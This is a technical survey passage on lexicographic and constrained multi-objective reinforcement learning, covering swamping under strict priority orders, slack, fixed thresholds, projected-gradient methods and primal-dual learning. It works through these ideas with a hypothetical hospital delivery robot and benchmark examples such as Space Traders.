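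GridNav is closer to the delivery robot's situation, because at every step the agent has a 0.1 chance of being moved in a random direction. LDQN had the lowest cost of all the algorithms but earned no reward, and plots of its paths show it mostly staying around its starting square. LA2C and LPPO mostly reached the goal, at a cost similar to that of RCPO and VaR_AC.

Swamping would produce this pattern. If every route to the goal passes near an unsafe square, the chance of a random push makes the trip slightly riskier than staying near the start, and the strict order rules out the trip however large the reward. A tolerance of 5% would hardly help, since 5% of an expected cost near zero is also near zero. If swamping is the cause, LDQN came closest to solving the problem it was given, and LA2C and LPPO earned more because they did not keep the strict order.

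However, a failure to learn could look the same. LDQN explored by taking a random action 5% of the time, and an agent that explores this way may seldom find a distant goal. If it never finds the goal, it has no reason to leave the start, where its cost stays low. The type of network was probably not the problem, since LA2C and LPPO reached the goal with the same simple type.

The published results do not show which explanation is right. One test would be to compute the lexicographically optimal policy for the grid by dynamic programming and check whether it also stays near the start. Another would be to train LDQN with the unsafe squares removed. If LDQN still never reached the goal, swamping could not be the reason.

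In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic. All the algorithms collided about as often as a random agent, but they learned to reach the destination more often. Among the constrained learners, LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" when the first objective is too hard, because they go on to improve the second.

In the policy-based learners, this follows from the agent setting k₁ to the level it has reached on the first objective. If it has learned nothing about avoiding collisions, it only has to avoid getting worse, and can otherwise pursue the second objective freely. This may be acceptable for a game, but a real car would complete more journeys while driving no more safely than at random. A designer might well prefer the car to stop, which would require a separate fallback rule.

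The researchers also measured how learning time grows with the number of objectives, using 30 randomly generated MDPs per trial, each with 256 or 512 states and four actions. Learning time grew less than proportionally with the number of objectives, so a long list of priorities need not make learning impractical.

### Projected gradients

*LPPG-RL* uses projection instead of multipliers to choose each policy update. For each objective i, the agent computes a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves that objective fastest. Among the directions d that make no objective worse (gᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every i), it then takes the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective.

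Suppose the policy has only two parameters, the gradient for safety is (1, 0), and the gradient for deliveries is (−1, 1). Following the second gradient would improve deliveries but reduce safety, since the dot product of the two gradients is −1. Removing the component that reduces safety, (−1, 0), leaves (0, 1). A small step in that direction still improves deliveries and, to a first approximation, leaves safety unchanged.

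Sometimes any update would harm at least one objective, and training stalls. To prevent this, the algorithm picks one objective before each update, with equal probability, and improves it while protecting only the objectives above it. If it still finds no direction, it moves up the list. The researchers call this subproblem exploration. They also use a projection method that took about 0.9 milliseconds with three objectives, compared with 18 to 27 milliseconds for general-purpose solvers. With 100 objectives, it was no longer faster.

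The researchers claim that the method guarantees strict priority, but the guarantee is weakest when the objectives conflict. Their theorem protects objective i only if the step size is at most 2gᵢ·d / (Lᵢ‖d‖²), where Lᵢ limits how sharply the objective can curve. In the example above, g₁·d = 0, so the largest step the theorem allows is zero. Any nonzero step α could reduce safety by up to ½L₁α²‖d‖². With L₁ = 1 and a step of 0.01, that is 0.00005, or fifty times the gap between Park and Slow. Later updates aimed at safety alone could recover the loss, but the order holds only approximately during training.

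The main experiments use a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent's priorities, from highest to lowest, are to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle, and reach the goal. The table gives average returns over ten training runs. Higher is better, and 0 is a perfect score for avoiding the obstacle. LPA is an earlier projection method.

| Learner | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
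|---|---|---|---|
| LPPG-PPO (the new method) | 98 | 0 | 427 |
| LPPG-PPO without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |

Only the full method learned to avoid the obstacle reliably. The others scored higher on the goal because they cut through the obstacle. But under the strict order, the full method ranks last in this table, because it scored 98 on the first objective while the others scored 100, and the other columns cannot make up the difference. The researchers attribute the missing two points to leftover exploration noise, and they judge each objective by whether the agent completed it. This is a reasonable reading, but it sets a "good enough" threshold for the first objective, which the strict order does not allow.

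A similar thing happened with a simulated humanoid whose priorities were to stay upright, then move forward, then save energy. Ordinary PPO, which adds the three rewards together, averaged 571 on staying upright, while LPPG-PPO averaged 543. LPPG-PPO did better on forward movement, with 108 against 62, and used less energy. Scores varied enough between runs that the difference in staying upright may be noise, but the results give no sign that LPPG-PPO protected its top priority better than ordinary PPO did. The researchers suggest that this is because subproblem exploration devotes only part of the training to staying upright.

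### How much experience the order requires

A convergence theorem describes what the agent eventually learns, but not how much it loses while learning. For each objective, regret measures this loss as the agent's total shortfall relative to a lexicographically optimal policy.

The first results were for bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (Hüyük and Tekin, 2019) proved that total regret stays below a fixed limit if the agent knows in advance what the lexicographically optimal arm yields on each objective. Without that knowledge, regret keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) improved on an earlier bound that grew as T^(2/3) over T rounds and extended the analysis to infinitely many arms.

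For decisions in sequence, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, give what they describe as the first regret guarantee for reinforcement learning with several objectives. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, which any finite MDP satisfies with one feature for each pair of state and action. Over K runs of H steps each, the regret on objective i is at most, ignoring constants and logarithms,

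(1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1)) × √(d²H⁴K).

The bound on total regret grows with the square root of K, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound on average regret per run. For the first objective, the factor in brackets is 1, and the bound is comparable to those for agents with a single objective.

The number λ measures how sharply the objectives conflict, as an upper limit on how much a lower objective can gain for each unit lost on a higher one. The algorithm needs it because filtering with a tolerance can discard the best action. Xue and colleagues give an example with three actions whose values on three objectives are [5, 5, 5], [1, 5, 5] and [4, 10, 1]. The first action is lexicographically optimal. While the estimates are still rough, the filter on the first objective removes the second action but keeps the third, since 4 is close to 5. The filter on the second objective then removes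 the first action, since 5 is far below 10. This leaves the third action, which is worse than the first on the first objective and much worse on the last.

They fix this by making the later filters wider. If the filter on the first objective has a width of 2 units of uncertainty, the filter on the second has a width of 2 + 4λ. In the example, the third action gives up 1 on the first objective to gain 5 on the second, so λ is 5 and the second filter is eleven times as wide as the first. The first filter must be at least 1 wide to keep the third action, so the second is then at least 11 wide and keeps the first action. The filters narrow as the agent learns, so it approaches the strict order without permanently giving up safety.

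For the delivery robot, λ is about 545,000. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, so delivery value is rescaled to give Fast a score of 1. Moving from Park to Slow then gains about 0.55 for an extra risk of 0.000001. The robot would need about 300 billion times as many runs to make the second objective's bound as tight as the first's. These are upper bounds, and actual learning could be faster, but the guarantee is of little use when the differences in risk are tiny.

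With two objectives, a finite λ also means that the lexicographically optimal action is best under a weighted sum whenever the weight on safety is above λ. Xue and colleagues leave open whether similar bounds are possible without this assumption.

Their guarantee also weakens if the linear model is slightly wrong. An error of ε adds a term proportional to ε × K to the regret over K runs, so the bound on the average shortfall per run no longer goes to zero as the number of runs grows, even for the first objective.

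### Norm violations ahead of reward

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis defended in March 2026, applies the same strict order of priority to social and legal rules. Its agent keeps one Q-function for expected violations and another for ordinary reward. A separate program, the judge, checks after each action whether the agent has broken a rule.

The judge weighs arguments that the designers have written for several stakeholders. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's arguments make an exception for taxis unless they are out of service. The police's arguments cancel the exception if a parking space is nearby or the road is high-speed. If the norm still applies and the agent has broken it, the judge returns −1 for that norm. Otherwise, it returns 0.

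The thesis gives two reasons for keeping violations separate from reward. If violations were treated as penalties and rewards had no upper limit, some reward would always be large enough to make a violation worthwhile. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation would not work either, because a negative reward would rise to zero and a second violation would have no further effect. The thesis also recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations whenever runs are sure to end, so that a distant but unavoidable violation counts in full.

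In the basic version, all norms count equally, and the agent minimises the expected number of violations. Designers can also rank the norms or give them weights. With weights, several minor violations can outweigh a serious one.

In this design, norms take strict priority over reward, at least before learning errors, since no reward can make up for a higher expected number of violations. The judge evaluates only what actually happened, so its arguments need not involve probabilities. But the Q-function for violations averages the judge's verdicts over all possible outcomes, so a tiny difference in expected violations can still determine which of two routes the agent takes, regardless of their rewards.

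## Slack: accepting slightly less than the best on the first objective

Slack lets the second objective decide between options whose risks differ only slightly. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, brought slack into MDPs because they found a strict order too rigid. A strict order rules out, for example, accepting a minimal risk in return for a large saving.

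### Lexicographic MDPs

Wray and colleagues define a lexicographic MDP as an MDP with several reward functions, an order of priority and a slack for each objective. If the first objective has slack σ and its best attainable value is V*, the agent may use any policy whose value on that objective is at least V* − σ. Among those policies, it looks for the best value on the second objective, allows some slack there too, and continues down the list in the same way. If every slack is zero, the method follows the strict order.

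Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference between slack and a fixed threshold with a journey. A traveller who is willing to take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible trip uses slack, while one who wants to arrive within 30 minutes uses a threshold.

The order of priority can also change with the state. In the main example of Wray and colleagues, a car can drive itself on main roads, and its driver may become tired during the trip. While the driver is alert, minimizing journey time comes first, with ten seconds of slack to allow for routes where the car can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving comes first. On a street map of part of Boston, the algorithm planned direct routes for the alert driver and longer, automated ones for the tired driver.

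The researchers also describe a four-state problem that no fixed pair of weights can solve without a specially chosen tie-break. Two states need a weight of 1/3 on the first objective, and the other two need 2/3. The slack in this example is zero, so the mismatch comes from the changing order of the objectives.

### The delivery robot with slack

The robot makes one decision per trip, so slack is easy to apply. Park has the lowest collision probability, 0.000001. A slack of 0.0000015 keeps every mode with a collision probability of at most 0.0000025, leaving Park and Slow. The robot chooses Slow because it delivers 60 units and Park delivers none. The first objective no longer swamps the second, but Normal and Fast are still excluded no matter how much they deliver.

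| Slack on collision probability | Modes kept | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.000001 | Park | Park |
| 0.000001 to just under 0.000099 | Park, Slow | Slow |
| 0.000099 to just under 0.009999 | Park, Slow, Normal | Normal |
| 0.009999 or more | All four | Fast |

A slack of 0.0000015 means the hospital accepts at most 1.5 more collisions per million trips than the safest mode would cause. The hospital doesn't have to say how many deliveries a collision is worth, as it would with a weighted sum.

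Among the modes within the slack, however, the priorities are reversed, because only deliveries count. Suppose engineers add a mode called Brisk, with a collision probability of 0.0000024 and a delivery value of 60.000001. Over a million trips, Brisk would cause 0.4 more collisions than Slow on average and deliver one more unit. Both modes are within the slack, so the robot switches to Brisk. Extra collision risk has no effect on the choice up to the limit, and beyond it no number of deliveries can make up for the risk. A weighted sum would instead give collisions the same weight at every level of risk.

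A designer can limit the reversal by listing safety again as a third objective and allowing some slack on deliveries. With a slack of 1 unit, Slow and Brisk count as tied on deliveries, so the robot chooses Slow because it is safer. This works only when the gain in deliveries is within the slack. If Brisk delivered 62 units, the gain would exceed the slack and the robot would choose Brisk again.

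### How the available options move the limit

The limit depends on the safest option available, even if nobody would want to use it. Suppose engineers add a mode called Off, which keeps the robot in a locked cupboard. Off has a collision probability of 0, so the limit falls from 0.0000025 to 0.0000015. That rules out Slow and leaves only Park and Off, neither of which makes any deliveries.

Making an existing mode safer can have the same effect. If better brakes cut Park's collision probability to 0.0000001, the limit becomes 0.0000016 and again excludes Slow, although Slow is as safe as before. Adding an emergency stop to a robot, which is sensible, could therefore lead it to stop all the time.

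The limit can also rise. Suppose the robot enters a ward so crowded that every mode, including Park, has an additional 0.01 chance of a collision. The differences between modes stay the same, so the robot still drives in Slow mode, now with a risk of about one in 100. Slack limits how much risk the robot adds by not choosing the safest mode, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

Setting the slack as a percentage doesn't help, because any percentage of Off's zero risk is zero. Ignoring modes that deliver nothing when working out the limit wouldn't be enough either, because a mode that delivered a single aspirin at almost no risk would rule out Slow just as Off did.

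One way to stop unused options from affecting the choice is to compare options two at a time. If two options differ in risk by at most the slack, the robot prefers the more productive one, and otherwise it prefers the safer one. This rule can go round in circles. Take three routes:

| Route | Collision probability | Delivery value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001 | 10 |
| B | 0.000002 | 20 |
| C | 0.000003 | 30 |

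With a slack of 0.0000015, B beats A because their difference in risk is within the slack and B delivers more. C beats B for the same reason. But C's risk exceeds A's by 0.000002, which is more than the slack, so A beats C. No route is best under this rule, and a robot that kept switching to the better route would go from A to B to C and back to A.

Measuring every option against the safest one breaks the cycle. Route A is the safest, so the limit is 0.0000025, and the robot chooses B from the two routes within that limit. If builders close route A, the limit rises to 0.0000035 and the robot switches from B to C, even though it was not going to use A. Wray and colleagues measure from the best option in this way, so their agents never face the cycle, but their choices depend on which other options are available.

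A weighted sum avoids both problems because it scores each option independently of the others. The strict order also avoids both, but it causes swamping.

### When small losses add up

Most agents make many decisions in a run, and the slack has to cover all of them. Wray and colleagues handle this with a planning algorithm called lexicographic value iteration. Like the learning algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, it filters the actions in each state with a tolerance τ, but here the designer makes τ large enough to allow a real loss on the first objective.

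The algorithm is not much slower than using a weighted sum. On the map of New York, the largest of the ten cities tested, it took about 16,200 seconds, compared with 14,500 for the weighted sum, and a version for graphics processors took 526. The algorithm converges if the order of priority is the same in every state. If the order varies, the proof needs an additional assumption, roughly that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed.

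To see how the tolerances add up, suppose the agent's first action is τ worse than the best one. If it acted perfectly from then on, its value would be V* − τ. But it may give up another τ at its second decision, which counts for γτ when discounted back to the start, and another at its third, which counts for γ²τ. The total loss is therefore at most

τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 per decision allows a total loss of 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1. To keep the total loss to 0.001, the tolerance must be 0.00001. In general, a slack of σ over the whole run requires τ = (1 − γ)σ, a rule Wray and colleagues prove.

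If the agent does not discount collisions, γ is 1 and the formula gives no limit. But if a run has at most H decisions, the loss is at most Hτ. A robot that made 100 decisions per trip with a tolerance of 0.0000015 at each could add 0.00015 to its collision probability, which is more than the entire risk of a trip in Normal mode.

Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this bound that covers only the two highest objectives. An example from Xue and colleagues shows why it doesn't extend to lower ones. In that example, the filters discard the optimal action, and with a tolerance of 1, the agent loses 4 on the third objective.

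The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent gives up the full tolerance at every decision. Wray and colleagues say that designers can relax it in practice. Tercan and Prabhu think designers would usually have to, because tolerances that respect the bound are generally too tight to express what users want. In the car example, with a discount factor of 0.99, ten seconds of slack over the trip becomes a tenth of a second at each junction. That rules out even a single three-second detour, although the driver was willing to lose ten seconds.

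### Slack over a whole run

Filtering actions one decision at a time can therefore be far stricter than the designer intended. Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) showed that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one within the slack, according to Miura, Wray and Zilberstein in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*.

For example, suppose the hospital accepts an additional collision probability of 0.000002 per trip, and each trip has 100 decisions. Dividing this equally gives each decision a tolerance of 0.00000002. At 99 of the decisions, all the actions are equally safe. At the other one, the robot can take a lift that adds 0.000001 to the risk and lets it complete a delivery. The whole trip would use only half of the accepted risk, but the filter discards the lift because its added risk is 50 times the tolerance. It does so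 however valuable the delivery is, so the value lost has no upper limit.

A larger tolerance would let the robot use the lift. But in a building where each of 100 decisions offered such a choice, a tolerance of 0.000001 per decision would allow up to 0.0001 of additional risk. That is 50 times what the hospital accepted, so no single tolerance per decision suits both buildings.

Pineda and colleagues instead apply the slack to the policy as a whole, by solving a series of constrained MDPs. Solving a constrained MDP means finding the policy that does best on one objective while keeping its expected total on others within set limits. The sequence is the same as in the policy-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, but the slack σ stays fixed, while their tolerance shrinks to zero. The robot with the lift now makes its delivery, because only the total risk matters.

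Each constrained MDP is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns here are the expected numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying each number by the cost of that action in that state and adding the results gives the expected total cost, so the slack is one more linear limit. The plain version of this program includes every state, so it is slow for large problems. Miura and colleagues found optimal policies faster with a search that adds states only as promising plans reach them.

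If the first problem in the series has a solution, so do the rest, because the policy that solves one problem also satisfies the limits of the next. Miura and colleagues consider this an advantage over constraints with fixed limits, which may be too tight for any policy to meet.

The best policy for the whole run may have to choose between actions at random. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With a slack of 0.3, an agent that always takes the same path must take the upper one, which costs 1 on the second objective. An agent that randomly takes the lower path 30% of the time has an average cost of 0.3 on the first objective, which the slack just allows, and 0.7 on the second.

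The delivery robot can also benefit from randomising. With a slack of 0.0000005, Slow is too risky to use on every trip, but the robot could use it on a randomly chosen half of its trips and park for the rest. Any positive slack therefore ends the swamping if the robot may randomise. With the earlier slack of 0.0000015, the robot's best policy is to use Normal on one trip in 196 and Slow on all the others, which raises its average delivery value from 60 to about 60.2. People in the corridor during the Normal trip face 50 times the risk of a Slow trip, which exceeds the limit even though the average stays within it.

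A hospital that wants the limit to hold on every trip would need a policy without randomness. Pineda and colleagues showed that finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. The strict order with discounted rewards is easier in this respect because it never requires randomness. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that constrained MDPs lose several convenient properties like this one.

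Whole-run slack also depends on where the run starts. If the robot replans halfway through a trip and measures the slack from that point, it can use the full allowance a second time. To prevent this, it must either keep to its original plan or reduce the allowance by the risk it has already taken.

There is also no guarantee that the robot will arrive. Miura and colleagues study stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. They prove that there is an optimal policy certain to reach the goal if two conditions hold. The first is that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal. The second is that every policy that might not reach it has an infinite cost on the first objective. The second condition is natural if the first objective is travel time. It fails if the first objective is to avoid collisions and the robot can wait somewhere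 safe for ever.

### Where researchers have used slack

Several researchers have placed the task first and safety second. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein studied agents whose models of the world are incomplete, so they may cause harm that nobody anticipated. The agent learns a penalty for these side effects from feedback, then reduces them as far as it can without giving up more than the allowed slack on its main task. This reduced side effects in tests on three problems.

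In this arrangement, the slack limits the loss of performance, and the agent makes itself as safe as it can within that limit. If the hospital ranked deliveries first with a slack of 15 units, the delivery robot would keep the modes worth at least 95, Normal and Fast, and choose Normal. Its collision risk would be 0.0001, and lowering that to Slow's level would require a slack of 50 units. Swamping is less of a worry here, but nothing limits the risk directly.

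In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) use slack in the same way to make policies robust against faulty observations. Their agent can see the true state while it learns, but once deployed it may observe state y when it is really in state x. They measure the damage as a policy's value without these errors minus its value with them. The policy must first come within ε of the best value attainable without errors. Among the policies that do, the agent looks for the one that loses the least value when the errors appear.

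The limit ε is necessary because perfect robustness is easy to achieve and mostly useless. Errors in observations cannot affect a policy that takes the same action in every state, such as a robot that always turns left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues see two advantages over adding a robustness term to the reward. The designer can set in advance how much performance the agent may give up, and the method keeps the convergence guarantees of the learning algorithm it builds on. However, the agent has no information about the errors it will meet, so the designers have to choose in training which errors to prepare it for.

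In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) make safety the first objective, measured by the cost of the worst step in a run. The second objective is the total cost of all the steps. They argue that in some settings one very dangerous moment matters more than a long series of mildly dangerous ones. At each decision, the agent keeps the actions whose expected worst cost is within ε of the lowest, then chooses among them by total cost.

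To apply this, the agent has to remember the worst cost so far, so that it can tell whether the next step would raise it. In one test, the agent crosses a grid on which most squares cost 20. It can reach the other side through either of two squares, one costing 90 and the other 30, and it takes the one that costs 30. After that, a step that costs 30 or less cannot raise the worst cost, so the agent's actions tie exactly wherever they carry no risk of landing on the square that costs 90. The second objective can then affect its choice even if ε is zero.

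The same ties let the agent wander forever without doing worse on its first objective. Zhang and colleagues therefore end each run after a fixed number of steps, 200 in their first test, and add a penalty of 1,000,000 if the agent has not reached the goal. This penalty is part of the first objective, so the slack also applies to it. An ε of 1 would let the agent accept, at a single decision, an additional chance of about one in a million of never reaching the goal.

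They do not bound how these losses add up over the run. Each of the 200 decisions can lose up to ε, so the expected worst cost could end up 200ε above the lowest attainable.

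## Fixed targets and limits on expected cost

Unlike a limit set by slack, a fixed target does not change when the safest available option does. Suppose the hospital tells the robot to keep its collision probability at or below 0.0000025 per trip. Park and Slow both meet the target, and the robot chooses Slow for its deliveries. If engineers add the locked cupboard or fit better brakes, the robot still chooses Slow, because neither change affects whether Slow meets the target.

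### Thresholded lexicographic ordering

Thresholded lexicographic ordering modifies the strict order by treating all values at or above a target as equal. Every objective i except the last has a target tᵢ. To compare two value vectors u and v, the agent replaces each uᵢ that has a target with min(uᵢ, tᵢ), does the same for v, and compares the results in lexicographic order. The last objective is uncapped, so more of it is always better. Gábor and colleagues set a target of this kind for the hungry ass's food.

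The robot's values on the first objective are the negatives of its collision probabilities, so its target is −0.0000025. Park and Slow are both above the target, so they tie on this objective and the choice between them depends on deliveries.

If no option reaches the target, the tie disappears and swamping returns. In the crowded ward, every mode carries an extra 0.01 chance of a collision, so none reaches the target and the robot goes back to the strict order. It parks, whereas slack would have let it drive.

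### Why thresholds break Q-learning

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the optimal Q-value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a single reward, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, because past rewards add the same amount to every option.

With a target, the best action can depend on past rewards. Suppose the robot must first deliver at least ten urgent packages per shift and then save as much battery as it can. It is at the pharmacy with time for one more trip. It should go out again if it has delivered nine packages and charge if it has delivered ten. The state is the same in both cases, so a table with one entry per state can't store both actions.

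The usual remedy is to include the total reward received so far in the state. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that if the agent discounts rewards, the state must also include the time step. Two runs can reach the same place with the same total at different times, and their future rewards are then discounted by different amounts. As far as they know, nobody had pointed this out for multi-objective Q-learning.

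### Mazes where thresholds fail

Tercan and Prabhu found failures even where the agent has no past rewards to remember. In their mazes, the agent's first objective is to reach a goal, which gives that objective's only reward. Its second objective is to avoid bad squares. The smallest maze has one bad square between the start and the goal. Walking straight through takes two moves and going round takes four. If the goal is worth 100 and γ is 0.9, at the start going straight is worth 90 on the first objective and going round is worth 72.9.

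Only the final move into the goal meets a target of 100. Until it can make that move, the agent considers only the first objective, so it walks through the bad square. A target of 72.9 allows the detour, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to finish. Once the agent is beside the goal, bumping into the wall and entering the goal one move later is worth 90, which still meets the target, and bumping into the wall avoids the bad squares just as well as entering the goal does.

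Slack doesn't solve this. The agent needs a slack of at least 17.1 to take the detour, but a slack of 10 or more lets it bump into the wall. Tercan and Prabhu show that a single slack can allow the detour and prevent the bump only if γ is below about 0.62, but designers usually set γ close to 1.

A longer maze has four rows of bad squares, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4. Each detour takes two extra moves, so a natural policy avoids the worse squares and walks through the others. Neither a fixed target nor slack lets the agent learn this policy. Values rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, so a target low enough to allow a detour near the start allows every later one. With slack, detours near the goal reduce the value most, so a slack wide enough for the last detour allows all the earlier ones.

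Tercan and Prabhu tried having the agent learn from the actions it takes instead of the best ones available, but its policy kept oscillating. They had more success with the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA), which adjusts the whole policy. LPA works on the highest-priority objective still below its target. It takes that objective's gradient and, if necessary, rotates it until it is at most 90° − Δ from the gradient of every higher-priority objective.

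With Δ = 0, this is the kind of projection *LPPG-RL* uses, and a finite step can still reduce safety slightly. A positive Δ leaves a margin against this. In the earlier example, with gradients (1, 0) for safety and (−1, 1) for deliveries, a Δ of 10° changes the direction from (0, 1) to about (0.17, 0.98), so each step also improves safety a little.

The method works, but not reliably. Tercan and Prabhu trained it ten times on each of two mazes and counted a run as successful if the final policy completed the task in 90 of 100 episodes. Seven of the ten runs succeeded when avoiding bad squares came first, and four of the ten when reaching the goal came first. Thresholded Q-learning fails completely on both tasks. In a harder test, the agent had to find a particular fruit in a branching tree, with six nutrients as objectives. Both thresholded Q-learning and projection with Δ = 0 failed, and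 LPA succeeded only with a suitable Δ.

### Space Traders

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) illustrates a further problem caused by chance, using a game called Space Traders. The agent carries a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect route that never fails, a direct route on which pirates stop it 10% of the time, or a teleporter that fails 15% of the time. The outward leg takes 12 units of time by the indirect route, 5.5 on average by the direct route and 0 by teleporter. The return leg takes 10, 7.9 and 0 units respectively.

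The agent should minimise its average time while completing at least 88% of its round trips. The table gives the success rate and average time of each of the nine possible plans.

| Outward route | Indirect back | Direct back | Teleport back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1, 22 | 0.9, 19.9 | 0.85, 12 |
| Direct | 0.9, 14.5 | 0.81, 12.61 | 0.765, 5.5 |
| Teleport | 0.85, 8.5 | 0.765, 6.715 | 0.7225, 0 |

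Three plans meet the 88% target, and the fastest of them, direct out and indirect back, takes 14.5. Thresholded Q-learning produces a slower one. At planet B, the direct route home is faster than the indirect route and succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the target, so the agent always takes it. Only the indirect route out then keeps the overall success rate above 88%. The resulting plan, indirect out and direct back, succeeds as often as the best plan but takes 19.9.

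Remembering past rewards doesn't help here, because the agent is rewarded for success only at the end. When it reaches planet B, it has received nothing, whichever route it took. It needs to account for the runs that never reached B, and it can't do that by looking only at its current state and its own run so far. If it takes the direct route out, pirates stop 10% of its runs, which is most of the 12% it is allowed to fail.

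Applying the target to each run separately would avoid the problem, but Vamplew and colleagues reject this for Space Traders, where the agent would have to take the indirect route both ways, for a total time penalty of 22. They think a target for each run suits cases such as medical treatment, where a patient cares about their own outcome rather than the average.

### Attempts to repair the learner

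In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) tried three repairs on Space Traders. They trained each learner 20 times with a constant learning rate and 20 times with a rate that shrank to zero. Each run lasted 20,000 episodes. The table shows how many of each set of 20 runs ended with the best plan.

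| Learner | Constant rate | Shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 |
| Failure scored as −1 | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics from all runs | 15 | 20 |
| Choice of a whole plan in advance | 14 | 20 |

When failures score −1, the agent at planet B can infer from its expected score so far how risky its outward route was. If it took the direct route, that score is −0.1. Going home by the direct route would bring the total to 0.7, below the target of 0.76 on the new scale, so the agent takes the indirect route. But when the researchers added one more stop on the direct outward route, the score on arrival at B was zero again, and none of the 20 runs found the best plan.

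The learner that kept statistics from all its runs had a similar weakness. When the researchers swapped the times of the two legs, the best plan became to take the indirect route out and the direct route back, but the learner kept choosing the old plan. With a shrinking learning rate, it did so in all 20 runs.

Choosing a whole plan in advance solves the problem completely once the learning rate shrinks, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions in each of only 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion plans.

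The constant-rate results also show how much noise matters near a threshold. In one run, the plan of taking the direct route both ways had a lucky streak that pushed its estimated success rate above 88%, and the agent briefly ranked it first, although its true rate is only 81%. In the journal version of the paper, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) explain that a small error at a threshold can make a very bad action look acceptable, whereas with a single reward the same error can only lead the agent to choose a slightly worse action. They also report that K-learning, an algorithm that Vincent published in 2024, usually finds the best plan, but it does so by storing the entire run, and the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

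With a fixed limit, an error that is the same for every option can change the choice. Vamplew and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a submarine that looks for as much treasure as possible within a time limit of 13 units. One plan yields 18.5 units of treasure but takes 14 units of time. When the researchers made every estimate too optimistic by 2.5, that plan moved from eighth place to first. A weighted sum would have kept the same ranking, because the error adds the same amount to every plan's score.

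### Constrained MDPs

The constrained MDPs that Pineda and colleagues used for whole-run slack can also take a limit that the designer fixes directly. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. There can be several constraints, but they have no order of priority among themselves. If they conflict, the designer can still add them one at a time, starting with the most important.

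Space Traders becomes a constrained MDP if a failed trip costs 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.12. The best policy chooses between two plans at random before each trip. It teleports out and returns by the indirect route 80% of the time, and takes the indirect route both ways the other 20%. Its success rate is 88%, the minimum the limit allows, and a trip takes 11.2 units of time on average, compared with 14.5 for the best fixed plan. Vamplew and colleagues describe a similar mixture and warn that such varied behaviour won't suit every application.

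Most learning algorithms for constrained MDPs are primal-dual, which means that they adjust the policy and a Lagrange multiplier λ together, as the policy-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues does. They work with the expression

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

The agent changes its policy to increase L. It also adjusts λ, the penalty per unit of cost, raising it when the expected cost is above d and lowering it when the expected cost is below d.

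In Space Traders, the two plans in the best mixture score equally when λ is 90. If λ is slightly higher, the agent takes the indirect route both ways and never fails, so λ falls. Once λ drops below 90, the agent teleports on the outward trip and fails 15% of the time, which is over the limit, so λ rises again. The agent spends 80% of its training on one plan and 20% on the other, so its average behaviour matches the best mixture. But the final policy is either too risky or needlessly slow, depending on when training stops.

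*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) examines this problem for language models, where developers normally deploy the last version of the model rather than an average of all versions. Even in a simple case, the updates can spiral away from the solution. Suppose one player changes x to increase x × y while the other changes y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0, but with steps of size 0.1, the distance from it grows by about 64% every 100 steps.

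Their remedy is to predict the next update of both the policy and the multiplier, then use the prediction to correct the real update. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimal one if the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. For a neural network, which can't represent every policy exactly, they prove only that the last policy gets close to the optimal one.

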